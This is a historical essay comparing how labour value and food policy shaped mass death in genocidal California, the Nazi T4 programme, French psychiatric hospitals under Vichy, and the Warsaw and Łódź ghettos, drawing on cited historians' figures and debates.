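Between 1846 and 1873, California's Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 to 30,000. Madley says in a Truthout interview, *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide*, that vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed at least 9,492 to 16,094 of them, and probably many more. He counts more than 370 massacres, as well as hundreds of smaller killings. His book *An American Genocide* (2016) lists the killings and their sources in nearly 200 pages of appendices, according to The Nation's *Naming America's Own Genocide*.

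The population fell by 120,000, and by these numbers direct killing accounted for between 8 and 13 per cent of that fall. Disease, hunger, exposure, forced labour and a shortage of births accounted for the other 104,000 to 111,000, roughly. The division is crude, because a population loses people to ordinary causes every year and shrinks only if births fail to replace them. Raiders who killed young adults and carried off children also reduced births for years afterwards, and body counts don't include that loss.

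The share of the population decline explained by killing also depends on the starting date, since the population fell by about 50,000 before 1850. If every killing in Madley's count had happened after that, killing would explain between 14 and 23 per cent of the decline over the next two decades. Its share was much larger in some places. If Johnson's report was right, settlers killed about a fifth of the Yuki in a single year. The attackers at Humboldt Bay killed a similar share of the Wiyot almost at once.

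Ostler accepts that disease was the main immediate cause of the decline, but argues that colonisation made it much deadlier, because people who had lost their land were short of food and clean water, and soldiers or settlers often drove them from place to place. Malaria, measles, smallpox, tuberculosis and dysentery spread in these conditions, as did syphilis, which had first broken out in the Spanish missions.

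Reservation officials were responsible for people whom the government had cut off from their own food. At the Nome Cult farm in Round Valley, as many as eight or ten people a day were dying of hunger and venereal disease in 1859, and residents were still starving three years later. A local man testified that about 300 people had died on the reservation in the winter of 1856–57 from carrying packs over the mountains, nearly naked, through snow and mud. J. Ross Browne, a federal agent, blamed corruption and mismanagement for the reservations' failure. Neglect and killing are hard to separate in Round Valley because hunger drove some residents off the reservation to hunt, gather food and take cattle, and armed settlers could then attack them.

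### The dispute over genocide

Madley applies the Genocide Convention's definition to California, as does Brendan Lindsay in *Murder State* (2012). Lindsay concentrates on the role of democratic processes, according to HuffPost's *Was The Murder Of California Indians A Genocide Or Tragedy?* Gary Clayton Anderson, in *Ethnic Cleansing and the Indian* (2014), prefers the term "ethnic cleansing". He thinks that settlers murdered about 2,000 people, that disease had already cut the population to 35,000 by 1851, and that neither the state nor the federal government had a policy of killing everyone. He also credits ethnic cleansing with helping Native people to survive, a claim that ICT's *A Strange Case of Genocide Denied* calls bizarre.

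Anderson's numbers are weak. Ostler shows that Anderson took partial counts, covering only the villages that surveyors and treaty commissioners had visited, and treated them as totals for whole regions. Anderson estimates at most 5,500 people for the country around the San Joaquin River, but one of those commissioners estimated 25,000 to 30,000 for much the same area. In late 1852, California's superintendent of Indian affairs put the state's Indian population at 75,000 to 100,000. Anderson also gives no source for his figure of 2,000 murders.

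A stronger objection concerns intent. Reviewing Madley's book, the historian Alan Taylor objected that governments in the 1850s were weaker and less united in purpose than the Nazi state, whose crimes the word "genocide" was coined to describe. Ostler replies to such arguments by defining intent more broadly. He counts disease as contributing to genocide because the United States meant to take the land and mass death from disease was a predictable result. Judges have generally read intent more narrowly.

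Michael Magliari takes a position between them that seems the most convincing. He limits genocide to campaigns of extermination and accepts that some communities suffered it, especially in the north, but doubts that most did. This conclusion doesn't require a statewide plan, because the Convention protects each ethnic group, the Yuki were one, and Jarboe said plainly that he wanted them dead. The vineyard owners of Los Angeles worked people to death, but there is no comparable evidence that they intended those deaths.

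### Whether replaceable labour removed a restraint

An employer who cannot replace his workers has a reason to keep them alive, and economists have since formally modelled how the value of labour might restrain mass killing. California seems at first to fit this idea. Officials protected the supply of Native workers as long as ranchers could not replace them, and much of the worst killing came after immigrants had arrived in large numbers, in districts where few employers had ever relied on Native workers. Racism alone cannot explain this regional difference, because white Californians despised Native people throughout the state and the same laws silenced them in every court.

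Demand for land could also explain where the killings happened. Ranchers had already taken much of the good land in the older districts, while in the north Native people still lived in the valleys that settlers wanted. The areas where settlers wanted land would largely overlap with those where Native labour was replaceable, so geography cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Some cases count against the labour explanation. The Pomo at Clear Lake were ranch workers, but after some of them killed Stone and Andrew Kelsey in 1849, soldiers sent to punish them killed at least sixty people, and probably a hundred or more, in May 1850. Employers also still wanted Native workers after immigrants arrived, because farm wages for white men in the 1850s were often more than four times those in New York or Pennsylvania. In 1860, the year of the Humboldt Bay massacre, the legislature made forced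 labour easier to obtain, even though non-Native people outnumbered Native people by about ten to one. In the districts where Native children were kidnapped, demand for their labour was itself a reason to kill their parents.

Madley's comparison of prices is the best evidence that employers neglected workers who were cheap to replace. White Southerners were hardly less racist than white Californians, but they had paid far more for their slaves than Californians paid for workers, so they had more to lose by starving them. This helps explain why Californian employers let workers die. It explains less about the killings by militias, whose members seldom employed the people they hunted and often stood to gain from their land.

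Demand for labour may have spared Native people in Los Angeles from organised massacre, but it did not keep them alive for long. Their numbers fell by 94 per cent between 1850 and 1870, compared with about 70 per cent across the state, although some may have moved away.

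## Psychiatric patients in Germany and France, 1939–45: gassing and starvation

In California, settlers who had no use for Native labour often wanted Native land, so it is hard to say which motive mattered more. Psychiatric patients had no land to take, but they used beds, food and nurses' time, and hospitals recorded how much work many of them did. During the Second World War, the German government gassed tens of thousands of its patients. In French hospitals, about 45,000 patients died, mostly of hunger, although nobody had ordered their deaths. In both countries, patients lived in closed institutions, and many people considered them incurable and a burden. France was under German occupation and shorter of food, so the comparison is not a clean experiment, but few historical cases come closer to one.

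### The T4 programme

In 1920, thirteen years before the Nazis took power, the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published a pamphlet in favour of killing certain incurable patients. *Die Opfer der nationalsozialistischen „Euthanasie-Aktion T4“* (Hohendorf et al., 2002) lists Hoche's criteria for a worthless life: no self-awareness, no productive work and a need for care from others. In the 1930s officials cut hospital staff and food budgets, especially for chronic patients. Hospital directors also proposed their own ways to feed these patients more cheaply, according to *Exclusion of adults*, a page on the German memorial website T4-Denkmal.

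In the summer of 1939, officials from Hitler's private chancellery presented a killing programme to a group of influential psychiatrists, and every doctor there agreed to take part. Hitler signed an authorisation in October and backdated it to 1 September, the day the war began. Bremer (2025), in *Kinder und Jugendliche der Landesheil- und Pflegeanstalt Uchtspringe als Opfer*, suggests that Hitler avoided passing a law because he wanted speed and secrecy and expected the churches to protest. Historians call the programme T4, after its office at Tiergartenstrasse 4 in Berlin.

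T4 sent forms to hospitals and homes throughout the country. Staff had to report every patient who had been in an institution for more than five years, as well as those with schizophrenia, epilepsy, "feeble-mindedness" or advanced neurological disease who could do no work, or only "mechanical" work. They also had to report criminal and non-German patients, but could at first omit the war-wounded and the elderly. Two psychiatrists and a senior reviewer decided from the form whether each patient should die. They rarely saw the patient, though teams of T4 doctors visited some Austrian hospitals and the Bethel institution.

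Grey buses took the chosen patients, often by way of another hospital, to one of six killing centres. A doctor there checked each person's identity and picked a plausible cause of death for the certificate. The staff then killed the patients with carbon monoxide. Relatives received a condolence letter suggesting that death had been a release.

By its own count, T4 killed 70,273 people in this way. Its statisticians also calculated how much food and money the deaths had saved. Any saving was small for a country at war, because the victims were fewer than one in a thousand of its people.

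### Who was chosen

For decades historians had to reconstruct T4 mainly from hospital and government records and from post-war trials. Then, in the early 1990s, nearly 30,000 of the victims' own files turned up in the archive of the East German secret police, as Hinz-Wessels, Fuchs and colleagues (2005) describe in *Zur bürokratischen Abwicklung eines Massenmords*. Hohendorf and colleagues began with a pilot study of 185 files. Half of the victims whose diagnosis they could establish had schizophrenia, and another 28 per cent had a diagnosis of feeble-mindedness. The median victim had spent about ten years in institutions. The researchers also sorted the victims by what hospital doctors had written about their work:

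| Doctors' assessment of the patient's work | Share of the 185 victims |
|---|---|
| Good | 9.7% |
| Fairly good | 6.5% |
| Fairly poor | 13.5% |
| Poor | 4.3% |
| Did no work | 44.9% |
| Did no work because unwilling | 9.2% |
| Impossible to classify | 11.9% |

These percentages do not prove that work saved anyone, since idle patients might have been just as common among the survivors. The group then studied a random sample of 3,000 victims' files. Bremer, reviewing the research to date, calls work performance and usefulness the most important criterion historians have identified.

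T4-Denkmal reports that patients who could work productively and without supervision survived most often. Those who could only pluck horsehair, weave mats or glue paper bags were at particular risk, as were those who could not work at all. Bedridden patients and those whom staff found restless, disruptive or dangerous were also much less likely to survive. Most victims were women, and T4-Denkmal reports that they were selected mainly because they were less able than male patients to work in the institution. It ranks these influences but gives no figures for them.

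Bremer compared the files of children and young people whom T4 killed from one hospital, Uchtspringe in Saxony-Anhalt, with those of patients of the same ages who survived. For patients aged 11 to 21, work performance was the most important criterion, almost regardless of how they behaved. Children aged ten and under were too young to be assessed on their work, so the deciding criterion was whether staff thought they could be educated. Most patients in both groups had the same main diagnosis, "congenital feeble-mindedness", so the diagnosis alone does not explain who died. The study covers only one hospital, but the finding agrees with the research on adults.

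T4 set a high standard for usefulness. Gerhard Schmidt collected nurses' recollections just after the war and found that 24 per cent of the patients taken from one Bavarian hospital had worked, as had, on a generous count, 72 per cent of those taken from another. He concluded that many of the victims were not the "ballast" Hoche had described. Hohendorf and colleagues reply that T4's organisers had meant the killing to include people who could do only simple work with support. Even so, 5 per cent of the victims in the pilot study had done work that counted as productive.

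The historian Götz Aly sees the programme as a rational plan by experts to rid society of people they considered unusable. T4's psychiatrists drew up plans to give curable patients the latest treatments, exploit the labour of some chronic patients and kill the rest. Dirk Blasius dismisses those plans as a response to the damage that the killings had done to psychiatry's reputation. The evidence on selection supports Aly, particularly since T4-Denkmal reports that whether an illness was hereditary made no difference in practice. That is hard to explain if the main purpose was to improve the nation's heredity.

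Aly's account does not fit the Jewish patients. From spring 1940, T4 gathered them in separate hospitals and killed most of them solely because of their descent, however well they worked. Usefulness could protect only patients the government counted as members of the nation.

### After the gassings stopped

Relatives and neighbours worked out what was happening, and clergymen protested. On 24 August 1941 Hitler ordered a halt to T4. According to the research that Hohendorf and colleagues summarise, he did so to avoid more unrest, rather than because T4 had met a target. Public morale had already fallen as the invasion of the Soviet Union slowed and Allied bombing increased.

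The T4 office stayed open, ready to start again, and doctors in many hospitals went on killing patients with drugs and starvation diets until 1945. Rudolf Lonauer, who ran the killing centre at Hartheim in Austria, also ran a hospital. Schloss Hartheim's *The Project* reports that he killed hundreds of patients at that hospital with drugs, most of them after the halt. The gas chamber at Hartheim also remained in use. Staff there killed up to 10,000 concentration camp prisoners whom the authorities had judged unfit for work.

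Hospitals now allotted food by much the same criteria as those on the forms. PHDN's *Wild Euthanasia* describes an order that told hospital directors to start giving more food "without delay" to patients who did useful work or were receiving treatment, and to educable children, war casualties and people with diseases of old age. Everyone else got less, supposedly because they were merely being looked after. Starving these patients withdrew their subsistence, but it was also deliberate killing, since the doctors had already shown that they wanted them dead. A hunger diet also attracted less attention than the buses that took patients to be gassed.

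As the method became less visible, doctors also began to kill people from old people's homes and workhouses, and teenagers in care whom officials considered impossible to educate. From the summer of 1943, officials moved many more patients out of areas at risk of bombing, and staff at selected hospitals killed a large share of them. Hohendorf and colleagues cite an estimate that the killing programmes together had more than 200,000 victims within the Reich. About a third died in T4's gas chambers. The rest include children killed in special wards and patients shot early in the war, and many died in ordinary hospitals after T4 had officially ended.

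A death from hunger or an overdose is easy to pass off as illness. *Mentally ill citizens as victims of violation of physical integrity and extermination*, a study of 366 patients from the city of Bochum whom officials transferred between 1940 and 1943, reports that hospitals had recorded mostly natural causes of death. Heart and circulatory disease accounted for 20 per cent of the entries, tuberculosis 18 per cent and lung disease 12 per cent. Historians therefore look for patterns in who died. Heesch, in *Überlebenswahrscheinlichkeits-Analyse und statistischer Tötungsnachweis*, followed 175 women transferred from hospitals at Rickling in northern Germany in November 1941. He compared how long they survived according to their ability to work, the care they needed and their behaviour, and presents the result as statistical proof of killing. If the women had died only of natural causes, their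 behaviour should not have much affected how long they survived.

So the halt changed how patients were killed and made each death slower. In the Polish ghettos the order was reversed, with starvation first and direct killing later.

### Hunger in French hospitals

France had no equivalent of T4, but it had a food shortage that German requisitions made much worse. The Vichy government had chosen to collaborate and gave in to Germany's growing demands, so food that might have fed French people went to the German war effort. Isabelle von Bueltzingsloewen, the historian who has studied the asylum famine most closely, thinks hunger probably killed more than 300,000 people in France. Her chapter in Bailer and Wetzel's *Mass Murder of People with Disabilities and the Holocaust* (2019) mentions infants without milk, old people alone in the cities and prisoners. About 50,000 elderly or disabled people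 died of hunger in hospices, although a smaller proportion of residents died there than in psychiatric hospitals.

Few people could live for long on the official ration. Those who could added to it with food from a garden, relatives in the country or the black market. Psychiatric patients could not leave to look for food and seldom had money to buy any. Many had lost touch with their families years before, so nobody sent them parcels. Charities helped political prisoners and internees, but they did not count psychiatric patients as victims of the war and already had more requests than they could meet.

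Before the occupation, the average death rate in French psychiatric hospitals was between 3 and 10 per cent a year. Legg (2017), in *The Impact of War and Occupation in Psychiatric Hospitals in France*, reports that it then rose to over 30 per cent in some cases. Von Bueltzingsloewen puts deaths from the famine at 45,000. Caire, in *À propos de l'hécatombe par carence dans les hôpitaux psychiatriques français*, favours a figure of about 40,000 and doubts that an exact count is possible.

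Some hospital doctors did nothing, but many asked local officials for food and fuel. From the autumn of 1941 a group of them campaigned through their professional society, and they raised the matter again at a congress in Montpellier in October 1942. On 4 December 1942 the minister responsible for health issued a circular that gave psychiatric patients substantial extra rations. It treated them as one of several vulnerable groups and did not require them to work for the food. But in February 1943 Pierre Martel, a member of the Academy of Medicine's commission on rationing, told the Academy that the extra food was unjustified.

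Deaths fell significantly in most of the hospitals. At Le Vinatier, a large hospital outside Lyon, the death rate rose steeply between 1939 and 1942, dropped abruptly in 1943, then rose again in 1944, when the fighting to liberate France disrupted food supplies. The circular probably does not explain all of the 1943 drop, since many of the frailest patients had already died and the survivors were likely to be hardier. But such a sharp fall in so many hospitals is difficult to explain without the food.

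### Lafont's charge of extermination

Max Lafont wrote a thesis about these deaths while he was a junior doctor at Le Vinatier. A few weeks later he and some trade-union nurses put up a wooden plaque stating that 2,000 patients had died of undernourishment as "victims of isolation and indifference", in the wording reproduced by Vie publique, a French government website. In his 1987 book, *L'Extermination douce* ("gentle extermination"), he argued that the Vichy government had taken advantage of the food crisis to get rid of patients it considered useless, expensive and a threat to the race. That June, *Le Monde* accused French psychiatrists of helping to exterminate their patients, or at least of letting them die. In 1998 the psychiatrist Patrick Lemoine went further and claimed that Vichy had organised the starvation, perhaps on German orders.

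Von Bueltzingsloewen examined a large body of previously unused records and found no plan to kill the patients. She regards the circular of December 1942 as the clearest evidence against one, because a government that wanted its patients dead would not have sent them food. She also found no psychiatrist who had used the shortage to call for killing incurable patients. Chapireau (2009), in *Mortality of psychiatric inpatients in France during World War II*, likewise considers the claim of "soft extermination" disproved.

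Armand Ajzenberg, a publisher and campaigner, instead accuses Vichy of failing to help people in danger, an offence that Vichy itself had introduced into French law. In *Abandon à la mort* (2012) he says that Vichy abandoned 76,000 patients and that its leaders had known of the danger since the spring of 1941. By his reckoning, the extra food would have taken a crumb or two of bread a day from every other French person. He argues that the circular came too late and provided too little. His death toll is far above the usual estimates, and von Bueltzingsloewen says that his book contains no new material.

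Still, his question about timing is a good one. The circular shows that Vichy did not want these patients to die, but also that it could have fed them earlier. If ministers knew of the deaths in 1941, they tolerated them for more than a year. That period is best described as lethal neglect, and it ended only because doctors kept complaining. Vichy's delay in starting relief differs from the Irish case, in which Russell's ministers stopped a relief scheme that worked.

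### Why the two governments differed

Contempt for psychiatric patients was common in both countries, but doctors behaved differently. Most psychiatrists in German hospitals took part in the killing or at least consented to it, and officials needed them to fill in forms and judge patients. French psychiatrists who wrote to officials were usually asking for potatoes or coal, and contempt for patients made French doctors' campaign for food harder. The German profession was also strongly attached to extreme eugenics, which had few supporters in France. Vichy's eugenic programme amounted to little more than a compulsory medical certificate before marriage.

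The German occupiers could have killed French patients, as they killed patients in Poland and the Soviet Union, but von Bueltzingsloewen finds that they never took any interest in the French ones. Cost alone cannot explain the difference, because the occupiers felt no duty to pay for either French or Soviet patients. They had a racial programme in the East that they did not try to carry out in full in the West. In the Netherlands, they and their helpers deported more than 1,440 Jewish patients from psychiatric institutions, while conditions for the rest deteriorated. Cecile aan de Stegge, in the same volume, counts at least 16,871 deaths from all causes in the country's 39 psychiatric hospitals between 1940 and 1945. The occupiers thus singled out Jewish patients and neglected others in the same institutions, though neither group was of any use to them.

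### The First World War

Many German asylum patients had already starved during the First World War, when the Allied blockade cut Germany's food supplies, although the government had no programme to kill them. Something similar happened in occupied Belgium. *Deadly vulnerabilities* (Majerus and Roekens, 2017) describes the slow death of a significant proportion of asylum residents there.

Even in Britain, which was neither occupied nor starving, more patients died during the First World War. Crammer's *Extraordinary deaths of asylum inpatients during the 1914-1918 war* shows that death rates in English asylums climbed to a peak in 1918. Buckinghamshire's county asylum had nearly 700 patients in 1914, and in 1915 it had to take 120 more than it had room for because the army had taken over other asylums. The Board of Control, which supervised British asylums, mainly blamed smaller and poorer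 meals. One doctor blamed a shortage of trained male nurses and pointed out that far more men than women had died. *Mortality among the Insane* (1919), a short report on the dispute, concludes that both causes had probably contributed. Patients could die this way without anyone wishing them dead, because the government gave food, beds and nurses to people it thought more important, and asylum patients were badly placed to object.

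Comparison with this earlier famine suggests that food shortage did not cause the starvation in German hospitals in the 1940s. Germany as a whole was much better fed in the Second World War than in the First, yet at Eglfing, a hospital near Munich, the death rate from causes related to starvation was about twice as high in the second war. PHDN adds that the patients on hunger diets were only a fraction of the hospital population, and that starving them made little difference to anyone else's meals.

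The available figures allow only a rough comparison of speed. T4 gassed about 3,500 people a month over some twenty months, whereas hunger killed fewer than 1,000 patients a month in France over roughly four years. Germany had more patients, so the difference in individual risk was smaller than the difference in monthly deaths. In the worst French hospitals, about three patients in ten died within a year. At Hartheim, staff usually killed new arrivals within a few hours, but starvation was slow enough to leave time for someone to intervene. French doctors campaigned for over a year before the circular, and patients who had survived until then could benefit from it.

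## The Warsaw and Łódź ghettos, 1940–42: from starvation to killing

Unlike Germany's psychiatric patients, the Jews of occupied Poland starved before the gassings began. From 1940, German officials shut hundreds of thousands of them into ghettos, which were closed city districts. From the winter of 1941–42, the SS, which controlled the police and the camps, sent most of the survivors to be killed. Until then, the officials in charge argued about whether to feed people they did not want, and they left a detailed record.

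The two largest ghettos had different rulers. Łódź was in the Warthegau, a German-annexed part of western Poland under Arthur Greiser. Warsaw was in the General Government, the occupied territory under Hans Frank.

### Dispossession and enclosure

Within a week of the invasion in September 1939, the German army forbade Jews to sell or transfer property. Officials then blocked their bank accounts and confiscated their businesses, and in October Frank made all Jewish males aged 12 to 60 in his territory liable for forced labour. In *The Origins of the Final Solution* (2004), the historian Christopher Browning finds that German agencies all agreed on taking Jewish property and labour and quarrelled only over who should profit.

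Greiser wanted to expel the Jews of Łódź but could not find anywhere to send them. He decided to enclose them until they had handed over their supposed hoards in exchange for food, and then expel them. His subordinate Friedrich Uebelhoer called the ghetto "only a transition measure". Those who moved in could take only what they could carry. When the Germans sealed the ghetto on 30 April 1940, it held about 162,000 people.

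In Warsaw, city officials objected to an early plan for a ghetto because four-fifths of the city's craftsmen were Jews and because nobody could feed a closed district. German doctors then warned that typhus would spread from Jews to the troops, and Frank agreed to the ghetto. The Germans sealed it in November 1940, confining 30 per cent of Warsaw's population to 2.4 per cent of its land. Early in 1941 they forced in another 66,000 people from the surrounding district, bringing the total to about 445,000. Craftsmen in the ghetto could no longer reach their customers outside. Legal trade had to go through a German office, the Transferstelle, which alone set the price of their work.

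Isaiah Trunk, an earlier historian of the ghettos, thought officials had the task of reducing the Jewish population through poverty and disease. Browning has argued since the 1980s that they improvised the sealed ghettos after expulsion failed, a view that Michman (2024) calls a first crack in the older account. Browning points out that men secretly carrying out an extermination plan would hardly have asked their superiors for more food or boasted of lowering the death rate. That seems right about most of the ghetto managers, though some of their colleagues hoped for mass death from the start.

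### The quarrel over starvation and work

Browning calls these colleagues "attritionists". They wanted to use hunger to make the Jews hand over whatever they still owned, and were content for them to die afterwards. The "productionists" wanted the Jews to work so that their upkeep would cost Germany nothing until they were removed.

Hans Biebow, a coffee importer from Bremen, managed the Łódź ghetto. By the end of August 1940, 70 per cent of its inhabitants had no money for food. When food deliveries stopped for some days in September and no hidden valuables appeared, Biebow concluded that the people really were destitute. Chaim Rumkowski, head of the Jewish council through which the Germans ran the ghetto, had proposed in April that residents work for their food. In October the German authorities adopted much the same policy.

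Biebow's deputy, Alexander Palfinger, objected. He wrote that the rapid dying out of the Jews was "a matter of total indifference, if not to say desirable", as long as it did no harm to Germans. By calling the deaths desirable, he moved from lethal neglect to something close to deliberate elimination. Before leaving for a new job in Warsaw, he tried to order 144,000 eggs a week for the ghetto, apparently to make his colleagues look soft on Jews.

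In Warsaw, Palfinger ran the Transferstelle under an official named Waldemar Schön, who also believed the ghetto had hidden wealth. By mid-January 1941, Frank's government had heard that food deliveries to the ghetto had stopped completely. The economist Rudolf Gater then set out four options: subsidise the ghetto, accept the consequences of underfeeding it, put its people to work, or loosen the seal so that they could trade with the city again. Gater calculated that 60,000 people making goods for sale outside could pay for a minimal diet for everyone in the ghetto. Schön said the ghetto still had enough wealth to buy six months' food. Frank sided with Gater in April 1941, and by May Schön and Palfinger had lost control of the ghetto. The banker Max Bischof took over the Transferstelle, and the lawyer Heinz Auerswald became commissioner of the ghetto.

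The productionists had won the argument, but they could distribute only food that nobody else had claimed. The rule in Łódź was that supplying Jews must not disadvantage other civilians at all. Greiser and Frank both refused on principle to raise Jewish rations, although their own managers repeatedly told them that starving people could not work.

### Rations and deaths

Officials in Łódź decided to feed the ghetto prison rations but seldom delivered them. Early in 1941 an auditor found that they were spending 23 pfennigs a day on each person's food, at most half the cost of prison rations. That January, Rumkowski had to give his workers potato scraps meant for horses, and 1,218 people died. The ghetto nevertheless became a large supplier to the German army. By mid-1942 it employed about 53,000 people, although Biebow had reported in March that workers were collapsing at their benches.

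Warsaw was hungrier still. In May 1941 a German army report put the ration at a pound and a half of bread a week. According to Stone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Extraordinary curtailment of massive typhus epidemic in the Warsaw Ghetto*, the official ration often came to no more than 200 calories a day. Browning gives these monthly deaths:

| Month | Deaths in the Warsaw ghetto |
|---|---|
| February 1941 | over 1,000 |
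| April 1941 | over 2,000 |
| May 1941 | 3,800 |
| July 1941 | 5,550 |
| August 1941 | 5,560 |
| May 1942 | under 4,000 |

Smuggling kept many people alive. In December 1941 inhabitants were eating between 784 and 1,665 calories a day, depending on their wealth and position.

The official counts probably missed many deaths. Stone and his colleagues compared them with the number of food ration cards, which fell from 445,000 in March 1941 to about 355,000 in July 1942. The ghetto's statisticians reduced the second figure by 8 per cent because families kept using the cards of the dead. That leaves about 118,000 people unaccounted for, compared with some 70,500 registered deaths. The 8 per cent is disputed, but even without it about 90,000 people are missing. A few of them may have escaped, but the researchers think nearly all died.

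### The typhus epidemic

Lice spread typhus, and they thrive where people are crowded and have no soap. The Warsaw ghetto's main epidemic began early in 1941 among newly arrived refugees. Officials recorded only 20,160 cases across this epidemic and a smaller one in 1939–40, because many families hid their sick for fear of punishment. Doctors in the ghetto estimated that 80,000 to 110,000 people had caught the disease. The epidemic began to collapse in late October 1941, just before winter, when typhus normally spreads fastest.

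Stone and colleagues used a mathematical model to find out why. It divides the population into people who can still catch the disease, are incubating it, are ill or have recovered. The reproductive number, *R*₀, is how many people a typical patient infects when nobody is immune. Multiplying *R*₀ by the share of people who can still catch the disease gives the number a typical patient infects at that point in the epidemic. The epidemic shrinks once this number falls below one.

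When the epidemic began to shrink, fewer than 10 per cent of the inhabitants had been ill. At least 90 per cent could still catch it, so *R*₀ must have fallen to about 1.1. A model with a constant *R*₀ matched the curve of reported cases only if 303,200 people had caught typhus, three-quarters of the ghetto and far more than any doctor there believed. The researchers therefore let *R*₀ vary and assumed that a quarter of cases had been reported, which gave about 72,000 infections, with transmission falling from June 1941. When they instead held *R*₀ at about 2 from that summer, infections rose to 196,000. Typhus killed about a fifth of the people who caught it in the ghetto, so the fall in transmission may have saved some 25,000 lives.

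The researchers credit the fall in transmission to the ghetto's doctors and self-help groups, who ran soup kitchens, isolated the sick, inspected buildings and taught hygiene in courses that sometimes drew more than 900 people. The model can show that transmission fell but not why, and food supplies had also improved a little under the new German managers. Still, a popular campaign against lice is a more likely explanation than luck. As in the French hospitals, people were dying slowly enough to leave time to act.

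In October 1941 about a hundred German doctors met at the resort of Bad Krynica. Professor Kudicke said that hungry Jews would keep breaking out of the ghettos and spreading typhus unless someone fed them, which he thought impossible. Jost Walbaum, Frank's head of public health, agreed that food would be the best answer but ruled it out. He said that the Germans could now only sentence the ghetto's Jews "to death by hunger" or shoot them. The audience applauded. On 15 October Frank refused Bischof's request for more food and introduced the death penalty for leaving the ghetto, and the Germans then shot Jews driven out by hunger as a danger to public health.

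### Höppner's letter

An SS officer in Poznań had already proposed a quicker method. On 16 July 1941 he sent Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations for the SS, a memorandum on discussions in Greiser's office. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, catalogues it as *Unsigned letter sent to Adolf Eichmann with an attachment containing minutes*, but the file mark, "L Hö/S", points to Rolf-Heinz Höppner, head of the SS intelligence service in Poznań. An English translation appears in the Center for Online Judaic Studies' *The German “Final Solution,” 1941*.

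Höppner described a plan to put all 300,000 Jews of the Warthegau in one camp near the coalfields, where workshops would employ them and fewer policemen could guard them. He warned that there might not be enough food for everyone that winter. He suggested considering whether the most humane course would be to kill those unfit for work "by means of some quick-working device", which he called "more pleasant than to let them starve to death".

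The memorandum treats the coming famine as beyond anyone's control, but Greiser's administration decided how much food the ghetto received. On 7 June, less than six weeks before the memorandum, food officials in the same city had promised Biebow that working Jews would get the same rations as Poles and the rest would get prison fare. Höppner could have asked the administration to keep that promise, but he compared killing people only with letting them starve.

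He also reported a proposal to sterilise all Jewish women who could still have children, so that the "Jewish problem" would end with that generation. The purpose was to eliminate the Jewish population. A shortage of food for one winter cannot explain the proposal, because the women would have gone on eating and working.

Höppner's last point was that Uebelhoer did not seem to want the Łódź ghetto to disappear, because he was making money from it. Höppner had heard that the Labour Ministry paid 6 marks for each Jew at work, while feeding and keeping him cost only 80 pfennigs. Officials who profited from Jewish workers had a reason to keep them, but not their parents or small children. Höppner told Eichmann that the ideas sounded "in part fantastic" but were feasible.

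Three months later, in a letter of October 1941, the ministry for the occupied East wrote in similar terms. It raised "no objections" to using a method associated with Viktor Brack, one of the organisers of T4, to kill Jews who could not work. Those who could work would go east as labourers. Jewish Virtual Library's *Gassing Victims* reproduces the letter. In the Warthegau, deportations from Łódź to the killing site at Chełmno began in January 1942. That May, in a letter to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, Greiser mentioned the "special treatment", approved by Himmler, of about 100,000 Jews in his territory. Holocaust Controversies' *Mass Killing Unit of Warthegau* (2017) reproduces the passage.

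### Treblinka and the work permits

On 22 July 1942 the SS began deporting Warsaw's Jews to Treblinka, a death camp to the north-east. In about two months it sent more than 260,000 people there, roughly 130,000 a month. If the ration-card estimate is right, hunger and disease had killed about 7,400 a month over the previous sixteen months. The monthly number deported was about eighteen times that figure, and nearly thirty times the monthly average of registered deaths.

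The deportations also greatly increased each person's risk of death. Hunger and disease had killed about a quarter of the ghetto's people in sixteen months. The Germans then deported about four-fifths of the remaining 327,000 in two months. At the death rate of August 1941, the highest in Browning's figures, hunger and disease would have taken nearly five more years to kill everyone who remained. The Germans lost Warsaw in January 1945, so perhaps half of those 327,000 people would have outlived the occupation.

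A job offered some protection at first. At the Wannsee conference of January 1942, where officials coordinated the killing of Europe's Jews, a representative of the economic planning office said that Jews in important war work could not be deported until replacements arrived. Reinhard Heydrich, who chaired the meeting, assured him that they would stay for the time being. Josef Bühler, Frank's deputy, asked for the killing to start in the General Government, partly because, he said, most of the Jews there were "not capable of work". In Warsaw, the Germans exempted employees of German firms and of the Jewish council from deportation, but within weeks they were deporting many of these workers too.

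Workers survived longer in Łódź. By spring 1943 about 80,000 people had jobs there, almost the whole surviving population, since the SS had killed most of those without work. In August 1944 the SS sent most of the remaining workers to Auschwitz. Elsewhere, the work itself killed many of the people the SS had selected as fit for it. The historian Peter Longerich, in an expert report published by Holocaust Denial on Trial, says forced labour generally led to "total exhaustion and death". A work permit usually delayed death by weeks or years, and some people survived because the war ended first.

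### Food or ideology

Götz Aly and Susanne Heim argue in *Vordenker der Vernichtung* (1991) that German planners thought Poland had too many people for its economy and saw removing the Jews as a way to modernise it. Aly's account of T4 also stressed usefulness. Christian Gerlach emphasises food in *Krieg, Ernährung, Völkermord* (1998), arguing that Germany's demands on the General Government's harvest helped speed up the killing in the summer of 1942. Stone and his colleagues also consider saving food a key motive for the industrialised murder of Jews.

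The employment figures give this view some support, although the Germans had created the unemployment themselves by cutting off the city's craftsmen from their customers. In June 1942 only about 28,000 of more than 300,000 Warsaw Jews worked in war production or outside the ghetto. An official who looked only at the labour market would have seen most of the others as surplus.

Gater's report also gives only mixed support for an economic motive. He listed underfeeding as an option and wrote that one could view the ghetto as a means "to liquidate the Jews". But he recommended work, and by 1942 his advice was succeeding. The ghetto's registered exports rose from 3.7 million zloty in January to 14.5 million in June, and passed 15 million in the first three weeks of July. Officials boasted that the ghetto had not needed a subsidy. The SS began to empty it on 22 July. By then its people were paying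 for most of their own upkeep, though they still ate food that others wanted.

Browning puts ideology first, and the fate of Soviet prisoners of war supports his view. More than two million of them had died in German captivity by April 1942. By then Germany was short of workers and began moving Russians from Poland to jobs in the Reich. The same shortage briefly raised demand for Jewish labour in Warsaw, but it did not stop the deportations. A year earlier the Labour Ministry had wanted to bring 73,000 Jews from the Warthegau to work in Germany, but Hitler forbade it because he wanted no more Jews there. When managers in Łódź protested in autumn 1941 that new arrivals would disrupt army contracts, Himmler replied that damage to the war economy was everyone's favourite excuse.

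In May 1942 Greiser asked Himmler for permission to kill Poles with incurable tuberculosis, using the unit that was killing the Warthegau's Jews. These patients were also unfit for work, and their disease was infectious. Himmler refused that December, perhaps because he feared the kind of unrest that had halted T4 rather than because he valued Polish lives. Even so, his refusal is hard to explain if the Germans were simply killing everyone who ate without working.

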